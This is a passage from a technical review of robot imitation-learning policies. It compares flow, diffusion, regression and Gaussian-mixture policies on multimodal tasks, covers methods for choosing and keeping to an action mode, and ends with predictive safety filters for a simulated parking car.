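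Recording several actions per observation requires a demonstrator who can start repeatedly from exactly the same state. A simulator or a motion-planning program allows this, but a real drive or operation does not. Where this is possible, the extra variety is useful. In a simulated truck-unloading task, ten samples from Chew Chia and colleagues' policy reached three of the four available grasps, while ten from the ordinary policy all went to the same one. The more varied policy did substantially better when a search procedure picked the best of several proposals, and when it was trained further on its own successful attempts. Variety also matters when a constraint becomes known only at deployment, because a policy that proposes only one grasp offers no alternative if that grasp is blocked.

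## Twenty-eight robot benchmarks where regression kept up

The regression policy in the bowel-grasping test failed every time because there were two right places to grasp. But on simulated benchmark tasks in robotics, regression often does about as well as generative policies, even on tasks that became popular because they seemed to have several right answers. Either those tasks rarely present a real choice, or a policy can handle the choice badly without losing many points.

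### The case for generative policies in 2023

Diffusion policies became popular after *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu et al., 2023) reported an average improvement of 46.9% over the best earlier methods on 15 tasks. The paper listed the ability to represent multimodal action distributions among the method's key advantages. Earlier methods had tried to represent these distributions in other ways. LSTM-GMM, a recurrent network, outputs a Gaussian mixture. Implicit Behavioral Cloning (IBC) learns to score any action for a given observation, then searches for the best one. Behavior Transformers (BET) choose among discrete clusters of actions, then refine the choice.

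Chi and colleagues illustrated the advantage with Push-T, the block-pushing task from the previous section, in a position where the robot could go round the block on either side. Their diffusion policy went left in some runs and right in others, but kept to one side within each run. LSTM-GMM and IBC favoured one side, and BET did not keep to either.

However, the diffusion policy also differed from its rivals in predicting sequences of actions, using different network architectures and training more stably than IBC. Chi and colleagues credited these features as well, so the 46.9% does not isolate the value of representing several modes.

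### The same networks trained both ways

In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared flow and regression policies on the same architectures by training three networks built for diffusion policies both ways. For regression, they set each network's noise and time inputs to zero and trained it to output the demonstrated action chunk directly. They also fine-tuned π0, a large pretrained robot model, both ways on LIBERO, a collection of 130 tasks with language instructions.

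Across 28 benchmarks, the flow policy beat regression by more than 5% on only a handful. The count includes several tasks twice, once with camera images and once with exact positions (the "state"). These are some of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the best of the three architectures at its best training checkpoint:

| Task | Observation | Flow | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | state | 0.98 | 0.95 |
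| Push-T | images | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Kitchen (four household subtasks in any order) | state | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Transport (two arms pass an object) | state | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Transport | images | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Tool-Hang (precise insertion and hanging) | state | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Tool-Hang | images | 0.78 | 0.44 |

Flow beat regression by a large margin only on Tool-Hang and Transport, which demand precision. There was almost no gap on Push-T and Kitchen, which researchers had regarded as multimodal. Architecture often mattered more than the choice between flow and regression. On Tool-Hang with state observations, regression scored from 0.40 to 0.68 depending on the network.

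Picking the best checkpoint makes regression look somewhat better than it is. When scores on Push-T with state observations are averaged over the last five checkpoints, the best are 0.95 for flow and 0.89 for regression, twice the gap in the table. In their own experiments on this task, Datres and colleagues got 0.83 for flow and 0.72 for regression. But neither kind of policy wins consistently. On BlockPush, where a robot arm pushes two blocks to targets, their regression policy scored 1.99 out of 2, while their flow policy never exceeded 1.61 and had dropped to 0.47 by the end of training.

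### Sampling and averaging at a fork

Policies with equal scores can still behave differently, so Pan and colleagues examined the flow policies at states where several actions seemed equally good. They chose a position on the block's axis of symmetry in Push-T; the start of an episode in Kitchen, when the robot could begin with any of several subtasks; and the moment before insertion in Tool-Hang, where human demonstrators had paused for different lengths of time. At each state, they sampled many actions from different starting noise, and the actions formed a single cluster. On Push-T, every sampled path went to the same side. The samples that led to the best results were spread throughout the cluster, so there was no sign of a hidden group of better actions.

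They also replaced the policy's usual random draw with the mean of 64 draws. If the draws had fallen into separate modes, this would have recreated mode averaging.

| Task | One random draw | Mean of 64 draws | Noise set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-Hang | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Kitchen | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Push-T | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The small losses show that these policies rarely need to keep modes separate. Such small losses don't rule out exceptions, though. If averaging between modes always made the episode fail, the Kitchen result would still be consistent with this happening in about 2% of episodes.

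Both tests examine the trained policy's output, which can have fewer modes than the demonstrations. For example, the diffusion policies that lost a direction in Zhang and colleagues' Push-T experiments would pass both of Pan and colleagues' tests. The tests therefore support the claim that flow policies succeed on these benchmarks without using several modes, but they don't show that the demonstrations had only one.

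### How regression copes with varied demonstrations

Pan and colleagues agree that regression averages conflicting actions for the same observation. In their toy example with two behaviours at one state, the regression policy took a path between them, while the generative policy learned both. They suggest that robot datasets rarely contain such conflicts because there are few demonstrations and each observation has many dimensions. Two demonstrators may choose differently in what a person would call the same situation, but the recorded observations differ slightly, so a network can learn a different action for each.

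The 566 demonstrations in the Kitchen benchmark complete the subtasks in many different orders. Over 1,000 runs, Pan and colleagues' regression policy produced about as varied a set of orders as their flow policy, although it always gives the same action for the same observation. Small differences in starting position were enough to change the order it followed. In Datres and colleagues' Kitchen runs with state observations, regression produced slightly more variety than flow (3.4 bits of entropy against 3.1).

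Chew Chia and colleagues accept this explanation. In their artificial task, the policy trained on one action per observation also kept to a single mode at new observations, even those far from the training data.

A policy that copes in this way has to change its action sharply between neighbouring observations. Some researchers had supposed that flow policies do this better because they compute an action in many steps. Pan and colleagues prove a limit on that advantage when the action distribution has a single peak. Let L bound how fast the ideal velocity changes with the observation, and let κ measure how concentrated the peak is (for a Gaussian, κ is one divided by the variance). Then

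sensitivity of the action to the observation ≤ L · √(1 + 1/κ).

The right-hand side does not grow with the number of steps, so extra steps alone don't allow sharper switching. Measured at 100 states with especially varied actions, regression was the more sensitive of the two, with 0.90 against 0.45 on Push-T and 14.1 against 12.4 on Kitchen.

A continuous policy that switches sharply between options keeps a high success rate, but it still steers toward the obstacle from some starting positions. The sharper the switch, the less likely a benchmark's random starts are to include those positions.

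### Demonstrations from a deterministic expert

Pan and colleagues also tried to remove multimodality from the data. They trained a flow policy on the human demonstrations of Tool-Hang, fixed its noise at zero so that it always gave the same action for the same observation, and ran it from new starting positions. They kept only the successful runs and trained fresh policies on them. These are the average success rates over three architectures:

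| Source of the demonstrations | Flow | Regression | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Deterministic flow policy | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

When each observation had only one demonstrated action, flow's advantage over regression shrank by 60% but did not disappear, so something other than multimodality must account for part of the advantage. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the human data may contain some hidden multimodality, and claim only that it cannot explain the whole difference.

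The 0.12 drop in the gap between flow and regression doesn't measure multimodality either. Half of it comes from flow doing worse on the new data and half from regression doing better. The new demonstrations also differ from the human ones in ways other than multimodality. A neural network produced them, which may make them easier for another network to imitate. They probably lack the humans' pauses, and they visit different states.

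Pauses in the demonstrations may matter a good deal. If some demonstrators wait before an insertion and others proceed, squared error favours a slow movement that none of them made, while absolute error favours the median. With one architecture, switching from squared to absolute error raised regression's success on Tool-Hang from 0.50 to 0.76, while flow's rose only from 0.89 to 0.93. With another architecture, the switch made almost no difference to regression.

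Pan and colleagues tested pauses more directly by recording data from policies with artificial delays, with and without added noise. If this variation explained flow's advantage, the advantage should have grown. Averaged over the three architectures, it fell from 0.17 on the deterministic data to about 0.13 on each of the two altered datasets. This counts against pauses as the main explanation, but none of these datasets contained a choice between two separate routes. It remains unknown how much of the original advantage came from conflicting actions.

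### Two supervised steps and some noise

Pan and colleagues attribute the rest of the advantage to how flow policies are trained. A flow policy learns a distribution, receives random noise during training, and computes its action in several steps, each with its own training target. They built policies with different combinations of these features and found that the noise and the supervised steps together were enough. Their minimal iterative policy (MIP) has both but does not learn a distribution.

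Write π(o, x, t) for a network that receives the observation o, a partly formed action x and a time t. For a demonstrated action a and Gaussian noise z, MIP minimises the average of

‖π(o, 0, 0) − a‖² + ‖π(o, 0.9a + 0.1z, 0.9) − a‖².

The first term trains the network to predict the action from the observation alone. The second trains it to recover the action from a slightly noisy copy. When the policy runs, it first predicts a₀ = π(o, 0, 0) and then outputs π(o, 0.9a₀, 0.9), with no random noise.

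On Tool-Hang, MIP succeeded in 80% of attempts, about the same as flow. Removing either the second step or the training noise lowered success to 54%. Keeping both but removing the training target for the first guess lowered it to 42%. MIP also matched flow on LIBERO, and it needs two network evaluations per action instead of nine. It was unreliable with one transformer on Square, a peg-insertion task with camera images, where it reached 90% success at its best checkpoint but averaged 4% over the last five, while flow averaged 93%.

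MIP's second step can correct a poor first guess, but it can't choose between two equally likely actions. In the earlier swerve example, with 70% of demonstrators going to +2 m and 30% to −2 m, the first guess is the mean, +0.8 m, which is inside the obstacle. An ideal second step, working in metres, would move this to about +1.08 m, just past the obstacle's edge. At an even split, the first guess is 0 m and the two swerves are equally plausible, so the ideal second step also returns 0 m and the vehicle hits the obstacle. Real networks may deviate from this ideal, partly because such intermediate actions are rare in training. But matching flow on benchmarks doesn't establish that MIP is safe when demonstrators split between two actions.

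It is still unclear why the two steps help. They do not make the policy better at predicting held-out demonstrations. With one architecture on Tool-Hang, regression had a lower validation error than flow (0.063 against 0.080) but succeeded in only 20% of attempts, compared with 76% for flow. When Pan and colleagues pushed the robot slightly away from the demonstrated states, the actions of flow and MIP stayed closer than those of regression to combinations of what demonstrators had done in similar states, a property they call manifold adherence. They know of no mechanism by which iteration would produce it.

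### Counting the modes in a dataset

The tests so far infer the modes from trained policies. Datres and colleagues instead estimated them from the demonstrations. Their method works as follows:

1. Pick a recorded state and find similar states in other demonstrations, taking at most one from each.
2. Collect the next 10 or 30 actions from each of these states and compress each sequence to two numbers.
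3. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the states and compressed actions together, then use it to compute the distribution of actions at the chosen state. This step reduces the risk of mistaking differences between the neighbouring states for different choices.
4. Draw 4,096 samples from that distribution and move each one uphill to the nearest peak of probability.
5. Count the peaks that attract at least 2.5% of the samples.

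They count peaks because several Gaussians in the mixture may together describe one cluster. On the four navigation tasks from the previous section, which have 2, 4, 16 and 16 routes, the method found 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92 modes. They then averaged the count over 1,000 states from each robot dataset:

| Dataset | Modes, next 10 actions | Modes, next 30 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 1.07 | 1.01 |
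| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Meta-World (varied manipulation tasks) | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| BlockPush | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| Bowel grasping | 1.47 | 2.27 |

The simulated benchmarks have close to one mode per state. Bowel grasping, where regression failed completely, has by far the most at 2.27, although this is slightly more than the two modes the researchers built into it. The ranking supports Pan and colleagues' view that multimodality plays little part in the usual benchmarks.

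The estimate depends on having enough similar states to compare. With a stricter definition of similarity, the Kitchen figure dropped to 1.00 at both horizons, possibly because too few demonstrations remained in each group to reveal a second mode. With a looser definition, the Push-T figures rose to 1.14 and 1.10. A count near one can therefore mean either that demonstrators agreed or that the data were too sparse to show disagreement.

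Averaging over the dataset also hides where the modes occur. If no state has more than two modes, an average of 1.005 means that one state in 200 has two. Every 200-step episode could then contain one real choice, and that choice could decide whether the robot hits something. Datres and colleagues note that the ambiguity may occur at the start or at branching points, with only one sensible continuation afterwards.

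Frequent replanning can hide a bad decision at such a point. A regression policy may start between two routes, drift slightly to one side, and then follow that route because the next observation favours it. This works when the robot has room to drift, as it often does in Push-T. When Datres and colleagues had policies carry out 30 actions between observations instead of 5, the regression policy's Push-T score fell from 0.75 to 0.33, and the flow policy's fell from 0.81 to 0.62. The larger drop for regression fits this explanation, but on Kitchen both policies fell to about 1 out of 4, so errors that build up without new observations also contribute a lot.

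### Adding randomness only at junctions

Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, built a policy around the idea that most of a task needs no choice. An ordinary flow policy always starts from pure noise. MARS starts from a mixture of noise and the robot's recent actions:

starting point = (1 − w) · recent actions + w · noise.

A small network uses the current observation to set w between 0 and 1 for each component of the action. When w is near 0, the starting point is almost fixed and already close to the next action, so one step is often enough. When w is near 1, different draws can lead to different modes, and the policy uses more steps.

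Without an additional loss, training would push w towards 0, because recent actions are an easier starting point than noise. Jia and colleagues therefore add one. For each training example, they find others with similar recent actions and measure how much the next actions differ. The loss penalises the policy only when its starting points vary less than these next actions do, so the rest of the training can still reduce any excess noise.

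The MARS experiments covered eight simulated and four real tasks. In one simulated task, a vehicle can cross an intersection safely by slowing down or speeding up, but an intermediate speed may cause a collision. The deterministic baseline, which starts only from recent actions, was erratic on the multimodal tasks and often failed entirely. In a navigation task with four passages, it sometimes reached the goal by settling on one route but frequently got stuck near an obstacle. MARS used the alternatives about as evenly as an ordinary flow policy did. On the real robots, it raised average success by about 17% over flow and cut the time to compute an action from about 28 to 5 milliseconds. Two of the real tasks had only ten trials per policy, so the evidence is stronger for the gain in speed than for the gain in success.

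The main risk is that the network sets w too low at a real junction, so that MARS acts almost deterministically where it needs to choose. The measure that trains w could cause this for a rare junction, because the examples with the most similar recent actions may come from ordinary stretches of road. It also captures only how far actions differ, so imprecise demonstrations of a single manoeuvre can look the same as two separate manoeuvres. An engineer relying on such a design should check w at known junctions as well as the overall success rate.

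### What a success rate can miss

The benchmark results are good evidence that regression can perform many manipulation tasks and that a generative policy's higher score need not come from representing several modes, but they are weak evidence about rare states where a wrong choice causes harm. Datres and colleagues ran each policy 600 times on most of their simulated benchmarks, which is more than many studies do. If one episode in 1,000 reaches a fork where a policy always collides, there is about a 55% chance that none of the 600 runs reaches it. Even if all 600 runs succeed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.5%.

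The scores also treat all failures alike, counting an insertion that misses by a millimetre the same as a collision, so a policy could improve its average through precision while becoming more dangerous at forks. A high score also doesn't show that a generative policy has an alternative available. In Zhang and colleagues' Push-T experiments, restoring the missing direction barely changed the average score but greatly changed what the policy could do if one direction were blocked.

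Engineers can find these failures more efficiently by starting the robot repeatedly at and around a known fork than by running more random episodes. They can also block each option in turn and record forbidden actions separately from ordinary failures. The bowel-grasping trial revealed the regression policy's failures in only 20 attempts because every attempt began at a fork.

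## A policy that outputs a mixture of Gaussians

A tester has to sample a diffusion or flow policy many times to find out what else it might do, such as pass an obstacle on the other side. A policy can instead output its alternatives explicitly, as the weights, means and variances of a Gaussian mixture. Sheebaelhamd, Tschannen and colleagues (2025) built such a policy, Q-FAT, in *Quantization-Free Autoregressive Action Transformer*. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network takes in the last five or ten states of the robot and its surroundings and, in the main experiments, outputs a mixture of four Gaussians over what to do next. Earlier transformer policies such as BeT first sorted actions into discrete clusters, a step called quantization that Q-FAT leaves out. One pass through the network gives the whole distribution, so an engineer can check the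 probability density of any action. Computing that density for a diffusion policy takes a lot of computation.

### How training divides the demonstrations between components

The method comes from Bishop's *Mixture Density Networks*. For an observation s, the density of an action a is

p(a | s) = Σₖ wₖ N(a; μₖ, σₖ²),

where N is the Gaussian density and each k is one component of the mixture. The weights w, means μ and standard deviations σ all depend on s. A network's raw outputs can be any real numbers, but the weights must be positive and sum to one, and the standard deviations must be positive. Bishop therefore converts two of the raw outputs, u and v:

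wₖ = exp(uₖ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ) and σₖ = exp(vₖ).

The softmax function converts the network's raw weight outputs into mixture weights. The means need no conversion. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, −ln p(a | s), averaged over the demonstrations.

The responsibility of component k for a demonstrated action is its share of the density there:

rₖ = wₖ N(a; μₖ, σₖ²) / Σⱼ wⱼ N(a; μⱼ, σⱼ²).

For an action with one dimension, the gradients of the loss are

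- wₖ − rₖ for uₖ,
- rₖ(μₖ − a)/σₖ² for μₖ,
- rₖ(1 − (a − μₖ)²/σₖ²) for vₖ.

Gradient descent raises a component's weight when its responsibility for the demonstrated action exceeds that weight, moves its mean towards the action, and increases its standard deviation if the action lies more than one standard deviation from the mean. The responsibility multiplies the gradients for the mean and standard deviation, so both barely change when the component has little responsibility for the action. Under squared error, by contrast, every demonstration moves the same output towards its own action.

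In the swerve example, suppose the two components start at −0.5 m and +0.5 m with equal weights and standard deviations of 1 m. A demonstration at +2 m gives the right-hand component a responsibility of 0.88 and the left-hand one 0.12. It pulls both means to the right, the right-hand one with a strength of 1.32 and the left-hand one with a strength of 0.30. A demonstration at −2 m does the reverse, so together the two demonstrations move each mean outwards. As the means separate, the responsibilities approach one and zero, and each component comes to represent one swerve. Two components with identical parameters would receive identical gradients and would not separate, which is why Sheebaelhamd and colleagues start Q-FAT's means far apart.

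The fitted mixture puts half its weight on each swerve, and each component has a standard deviation of 0.2 m. Its average negative log-likelihood is 0.50 nats per demonstration, compared with 2.12 for the best single Gaussian. This difference of 1.61 nats makes a typical demonstration about five times as likely under the mixture. A random draw from the mixture lands on the obstacle about 3 times in 10 million, compared with 38% of the time for the single Gaussian.

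Bishop tested the method on a simulated two-link robot arm with links of length 0.8 and 0.2. He trained the networks on 1,000 random examples to output the joint angles for a given hand position. Averaging the elbow-up and elbow-down solutions always straightens the arm, so the regression network sent the hand to the outer edge of its reach wherever both solutions existed. Its typical positioning error was 0.0578. A mixture with two components reduced the error to 0.0053.

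### Q-FAT on the benchmarks

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues compared Q-FAT with diffusion policies and with VQ-BeT, a successor to BeT that uses a neural network to learn its discrete actions. The tasks included Multimodal Ant, in which a simulated four-legged robot visits four places in any order.

| Task | Best possible | Q-FAT | VQ-BeT | Better of two diffusion policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, state | 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
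| Push-T, images | 1 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Kitchen | 4 | 3.84 | 3.66 | 3.44 |
| Multimodal Ant | 4 | 3.30 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| BlockPush | 2 | 1.96 | 1.84 | 1.83 |

Q-FAT scored highest on all five, but some margins are small. The scores come from the best training checkpoint, and those for the other methods are taken from an earlier publication. Q-FAT also completed subtasks in the most varied orders on Kitchen and Ant, though not on BlockPush. The results at least show that a mixture can compete with the newer generative policies. LSTM-GMM, the mixture policy in Chi and colleagues' comparison, had performed poorly, but Sheebaelhamd and colleagues attribute this to its recurrent network rather than the mixture.

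In both Kitchen and BlockPush, Q-FAT had a single active mode for about 70% of each run. This broadly agrees with Datres and colleagues' finding that most states in these datasets have one mode.

In some training runs, the likelihood loss kept falling on both training and held-out data while the robot's performance got worse. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues suspect that the network was extrapolating from patterns in the recent states without learning what caused the actions. Randomly hiding some of those states during training helped.

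### When the fit goes wrong

Training can also leave one wide Gaussian over both modes. *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization* (Chen, Bayrooti and Morad, 2026) uses the entropy of the learned weights to measure how often this happens. With two components, the entropy is 0.69 when they share the weight equally and zero when one has all of it. On data from two well-separated Gaussians, ordinary training reached 0.67 and 0.69 with small training steps but 0.01 with large ones. In a harder test, where a network had to predict two crossing sine waves, the entropy averaged 0.41, 0.56 and 0.42 over five runs at each of three step sizes. Two, one and two complete collapses out of five would produce these averages and their spreads, so the same training code can give a good mixture with one random seed and mode averaging with another.

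The gradient formula explains part of the problem. The gradient for a component's mean is divided by the square of its standard deviation, so the mean of a component that covers both swerves, with a standard deviation of about 2 m, moves about 100 times more slowly than that of a component with a standard deviation of 0.2 m and the same responsibility and error. Chen and colleagues multiply this gradient by σₖ²/wₖ, which turns it into (rₖ/wₖ)(μₖ − a) and removes the division by the variance. With this change, the entropy was 0.69 at all three step sizes in the sine-wave test, and training took practically no longer. They did not test it on a robot policy. *Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks* had already reported mode collapse in 2019, even with special regularisation intended to help training.

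An engineer also has to choose the number of components. If there are fewer components than modes, either one component has to cover several modes or some modes are left out. Extra components usually do little harm because, as Bishop noted, the network can give them tiny weights or place them on top of one another. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues tried 2, 4, 8 and 16 components on Kitchen and BlockPush and found almost no effect on success, although going from two to four increased the variety of behaviour on Kitchen by 18%. Training left many surplus components nearly unused, especially on BlockPush, where actions have two dimensions, compared with nine on Kitchen.

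Mixtures become harder to use as the number of action dimensions d grows. If each dimension has its own variance, a component needs 2d + 1 outputs, so four components need 76 for one Kitchen action and 724 for a chunk of ten. These components don't represent correlations within a mode, such as the similarity between consecutive actions in a chunk. Representing them all would take 16,744 outputs for the chunk. The number of modes can also multiply. For example, a chunk that spans three independent left-or-right choices has eight modes.

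Another flaw of the likelihood is that it has no upper limit. If one component is centred exactly on a single demonstration and its standard deviation shrinks towards zero, the density there grows without bound while the other components cover the remaining data. Bishop's exponential keeps the standard deviation above zero but lets it come arbitrarily close. *Quantifying Multimodality in World Models* (Sedlmeier, Kölle and colleagues, 2021) uses a different function with a floor of 10⁻⁷, mainly for numerical stability. A floor based on the precision of the robot or its sensors would do more to prevent these spikes in density.

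Finally, a mixture of two Gaussians can have only one mode. Two equally weighted Gaussians with the same standard deviation have separate peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Otherwise, the mixture has a single peak halfway between them. In the swerve example, a network that overestimated both standard deviations at more than 2 m would have its only peak in the middle of the obstacle, even if both means were correct.

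The weights don't reveal such a merger. Sedlmeier and colleagues point out that the entropy of two equal weights is the same whether the components are identical or far apart. They propose averaging the KL divergence between every pair of components, weighted by both components' weights, which gives zero for identical components and 100 for the fitted swerves. They want to detect multimodal predictions so that a system can switch to a safe policy or hand over to a human. In two or more dimensions, a mixture can also have more peaks than components. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues show this with two elongated Gaussians that cross and create a third peak where they overlap.

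### Choosing an action from the mixture

Even a perfect mixture only describes what demonstrators do, so the controller still has to pick an action. The mean of the mixture, Σₖ wₖμₖ, is the same value that a regression policy learns, so a controller that outputs the mean loses the benefit of modeling a mixture.

To sample an action, the policy picks a component at random according to the weights and then draws an action from it. The action normally lands near one of the swerves, but it can land in a tail. The chance that a draw falls more than three standard deviations from its component's centre is 0.27%, but over 1,000 steps the chance of at least one such draw is about 93%. Q-FAT reduces this risk by multiplying the variances by one millionth when it acts, so it still picks a component at random but outputs almost exactly that component's centre. This improved the scores on Kitchen and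 Push-T by about 7%. On Multimodal Ant with only two components, it cut performance by 65%, possibly because two components had to cover more than two choices, which would put their centres between the demonstrated actions. With more components, the difference disappeared.

The controller can also take the most probable action. If the components barely overlap, the highest peak is close to the centre of the component with the largest wₖ/σₖᵈ. However, a component with little weight can have the highest peak if its variance is small enough. Suppose a third component has a weight of 2% but has shrunk to a standard deviation of 0.002 m around one careless demonstration. Its peak is about four times as high as those of the two real swerves. Bishop therefore suggests choosing the component with the largest weight when a problem has several distinct solutions. *Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Demonstration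 using Mixture Density Networks with Sampling-Free Variance Modeling* (2017) applies this largest-weight rule to learned controllers. If components overlap, the controller can search for the true peaks by starting at each centre and moving uphill in probability density, as one version of Q-FAT does.

Choosing the heaviest component also lets the policy switch sides of the obstacle without passing through the middle, which a continuous policy cannot do. As the vehicle's starting position changes, the weights can change smoothly from 51/49 to 49/51 while the chosen action jumps from one side to the other. In Bishop's terms, this is a discontinuous choice made from continuous network outputs. Near an even split, however, a little sensor noise can reverse the choice from one moment to the next.

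### Keeping to the chosen side

A random draw at every step makes such reversals common, which is how Peng and colleagues explained their generative policy's collisions. If both swerves stay equally likely, the chance that five draws in a row all fall on the same side is 1 in 16. Q-FAT's history of recent states helps once the robot has visibly begun to turn, but in the first few steps that history contains little evidence of a turn.

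Executing a whole action chunk keeps the robot on one side for longer, at the cost of reacting late. Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Decoding*, measured this trade-off with VQ-BeT on Push-T, adding random disturbances to the robot's movements. The figures are success rates in per cent:

| Method | No noise | Moderate noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute a sampled chunk before drawing again | 64.0 | 26.9 | 13.0 |
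| Draw a new chunk at every step | 48.9 | 38.3 | 29.5 |
| Bidirectional Decoding at every step | 54.4 | 45.3 | 31.7 |

Their method draws a batch of chunks at every step and favours those close to the plan chosen a moment earlier. It also favours chunks that resemble the output of the well-trained policy and differ from that of an early, poorly trained version. If the two sides are equally likely, 16 draws almost certainly include one on the side already chosen, but the chance falls to about 39% if that side now has only a 3% probability. Over seven simulated tasks with a diffusion policy, the method achieved a 32% relative improvement over drawing afresh. On the Push-T test above, a batch of 16 raised the computing time from 13 to 26 milliseconds.

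A common alternative is temporal ensembling. The robot requests a new chunk at every step, so it has several predictions for the present moment, made at different times, and it executes their weighted mean. *BAKU* (2024), which presents a policy for many manipulation tasks, reports that this was important for smooth and precise motion. But if some of the overlapping chunks swerve left and others right, their average can hit the obstacle. Even a single switch from one side to the other is dangerous, because the average moves across gradually as new predictions replace old ones.

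Zhan, Xu and colleagues (*SEAM*, 2026) tested averaging on ten long tasks from LIBERO, using π0.5, a successor to π0. Averaging removed most of the jerkiness between chunks but reduced success from 94.8% to 82.7% over 1,300 episodes. The drop is too large to be chance, but blended modes may not explain all of it. On the task with the largest drop, they found that averaging blurred the timing of contact and delayed the grasp, which could happen even with only one mode.

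Their own method gently steers each new chunk towards the unexecuted part of the previous one as the flow policy generates it. This reduced the jerkiness between chunks by 28% and left the success rate about the same, at 95.7%. Doubling the steering strength lowered the success rate to 89.5%. A stronger method from earlier work sometimes continued a grasp that had already failed, so a controller needs a way to abandon its choice as well as keep it.

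Some evidence also favours averaging. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) argues that a chunked policy acts as an implicit ensemble, because it learns to predict the same moment from observations of different ages, and combining those predictions can reduce their errors. This is compatible with the swerve example because averaging helps when the predictions scatter around one mode but hurts when they belong to different modes. Liu and colleagues' results fit this account. Averaging alone lowered performance on two of their seven tasks, but adding it to Bidirectional Decoding, which first selects chunks that agree with the previous plan, raised the overall improvement from 32% to 46%. *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) keeps the overlapping predictions as separate candidates and selects one instead of averaging them.

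### Selecting the mode with the best expected return

The heaviest component represents the most popular action, which need not be the best. If the data also record rewards, a controller can compare the modes by their consequences. Wang, Jin and Montana (2025), in *Learning on One Mode*, do this for offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from recorded actions and rewards without further trials. Their method, LOM, works as follows:

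1. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the recorded actions in each state, then freeze it.
2. Learn a function Q(s, a) that estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s and then behaving as in the recordings.
3. Score each component by the average of Q over its actions.
4. Draw actions from the component with the highest score and train a new policy, a single Gaussian, to imitate them, giving more weight to those with a higher Q.

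Wang and colleagues prove that choosing the best-scoring component in every state does at least as well as the recorded behaviour. The proof assumes the mixture and the values are exact, but in practice the method must estimate both from the recordings.

The clearest test used three simulated robot-arm tasks with four possible goals. One goal earned a reward of 2 and the other three earned 1, and the data contained expert demonstrations of all four.

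| Policy | Reach | Push | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian, imitation | 14.3 | 11.8 | 3.6 |
| Gaussian mixture, imitation | 17.1 | 18.9 | 8.1 |
| Single Gaussian, weighted by reward | 32.4 | 26.8 | 22.7 |
| LOM | 47.2 | 44.3 | 34.2 |

The mixture scored only 17 on the reaching task. If it had chosen a goal at random, kept to it and reached it as efficiently as LOM reached the best one, it would have averaged 1.25 for every 2 that LOM earned, or about 30 on this task. Switching between goals during an episode would explain the shortfall, although Wang and colleagues did not test for it.

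On D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, LOM had the best or equal best score on 12 of 15 simulated walking and running tasks. Six of those results were within half a point of the nearest rival on a scale where 100 is expert performance, so the advantage is much clearer on the four-goal tasks. On those tasks, when LOM used two components, the chosen one was so wide that LOM imitated actions outside the data. With 20 or more, the chosen component shrank almost to a point.

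Selecting a component by its average return does not guarantee safety. Suppose 99% of the actions in one component earn 10 and the other 1% cause a collision with a penalty of 100. The component's average is 8.9, so LOM selects it over a component that always earns 8. LOM would select the second component only if the penalty exceeded 190. LOM's last step also brings back the gap problem of continuous policies, because the mean of its final single Gaussian normally varies continuously with the state. Keeping the mixture and selecting a component at each decision would avoid this problem, but the controller would then need a separate way to keep to its choice from one decision to the next.

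## A parking car with four manoeuvres and a safety filter

Every method in the previous section for choosing an action from a mixture can still choose one that hits something. Engineers therefore often place a safety filter between the policy and the machine. The filter changes an action only if it would break a stated constraint, such as a minimum distance from obstacles, and changes it as little as possible. Most filters take a single proposed action, but Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, built one that takes a Gaussian mixture of manoeuvres and tested it on a simulated car with four places to park.

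### From one proposal to a standstill

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe a predictive safety filter, which plans a short way ahead:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter uses a model of the machine to search for a plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposal. Every step of the plan must satisfy the constraints. The plan must also end in a terminal safe set, a region where a known backup controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely.
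3. If such a plan exists, the machine carries out its first action and the process repeats.
4. If none exists, the machine follows the rest of the last valid plan into the terminal set, where the backup controller takes over.

With a correct model, the safety filter keeps the machine safe even if the policy is bad. However, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that minor deviations from the model can make such a filter fail, and they add a recovery procedure for that case.

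A simpler kind of filter uses only the current state. It has a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary, and it requires h to fall no faster than α·h. If h is the distance to a wall and α is 1 per second, a car 2 m away may approach at up to 2 m/s, and a car 0.5 m away at up to 0.5 m/s. This keeps the car from hitting the wall, but the car won't get round it if the policy keeps steering straight at it.

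In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that, for a machine that can move in any direction, the unwanted resting points are the places on the boundary where the original controller pushes straight into the obstacle, so that the filter's correction cancels all the motion. Describing the same safe region with a different barrier function does not remove them. Some are hard to reach by accident, but the machine settles at others from a whole region of starting positions. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* calls them deadlocks, and Mestres, Chen and colleagues note that engineers usually add a navigation layer to avoid them.

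Planning ahead helps only if the plan reaches far enough. Jun and Joa's car moves at up to 3 m/s and its plans last 1 or 2 seconds, so they extend at most 3 or 6 metres. Suppose the policy proposes a trajectory to the right, but a wall blocks it. A detour to the left would deviate more from this proposal than stopping at the wall would, so the filter stops the car. The comparison has the same result at the next step, so the car stays stopped.

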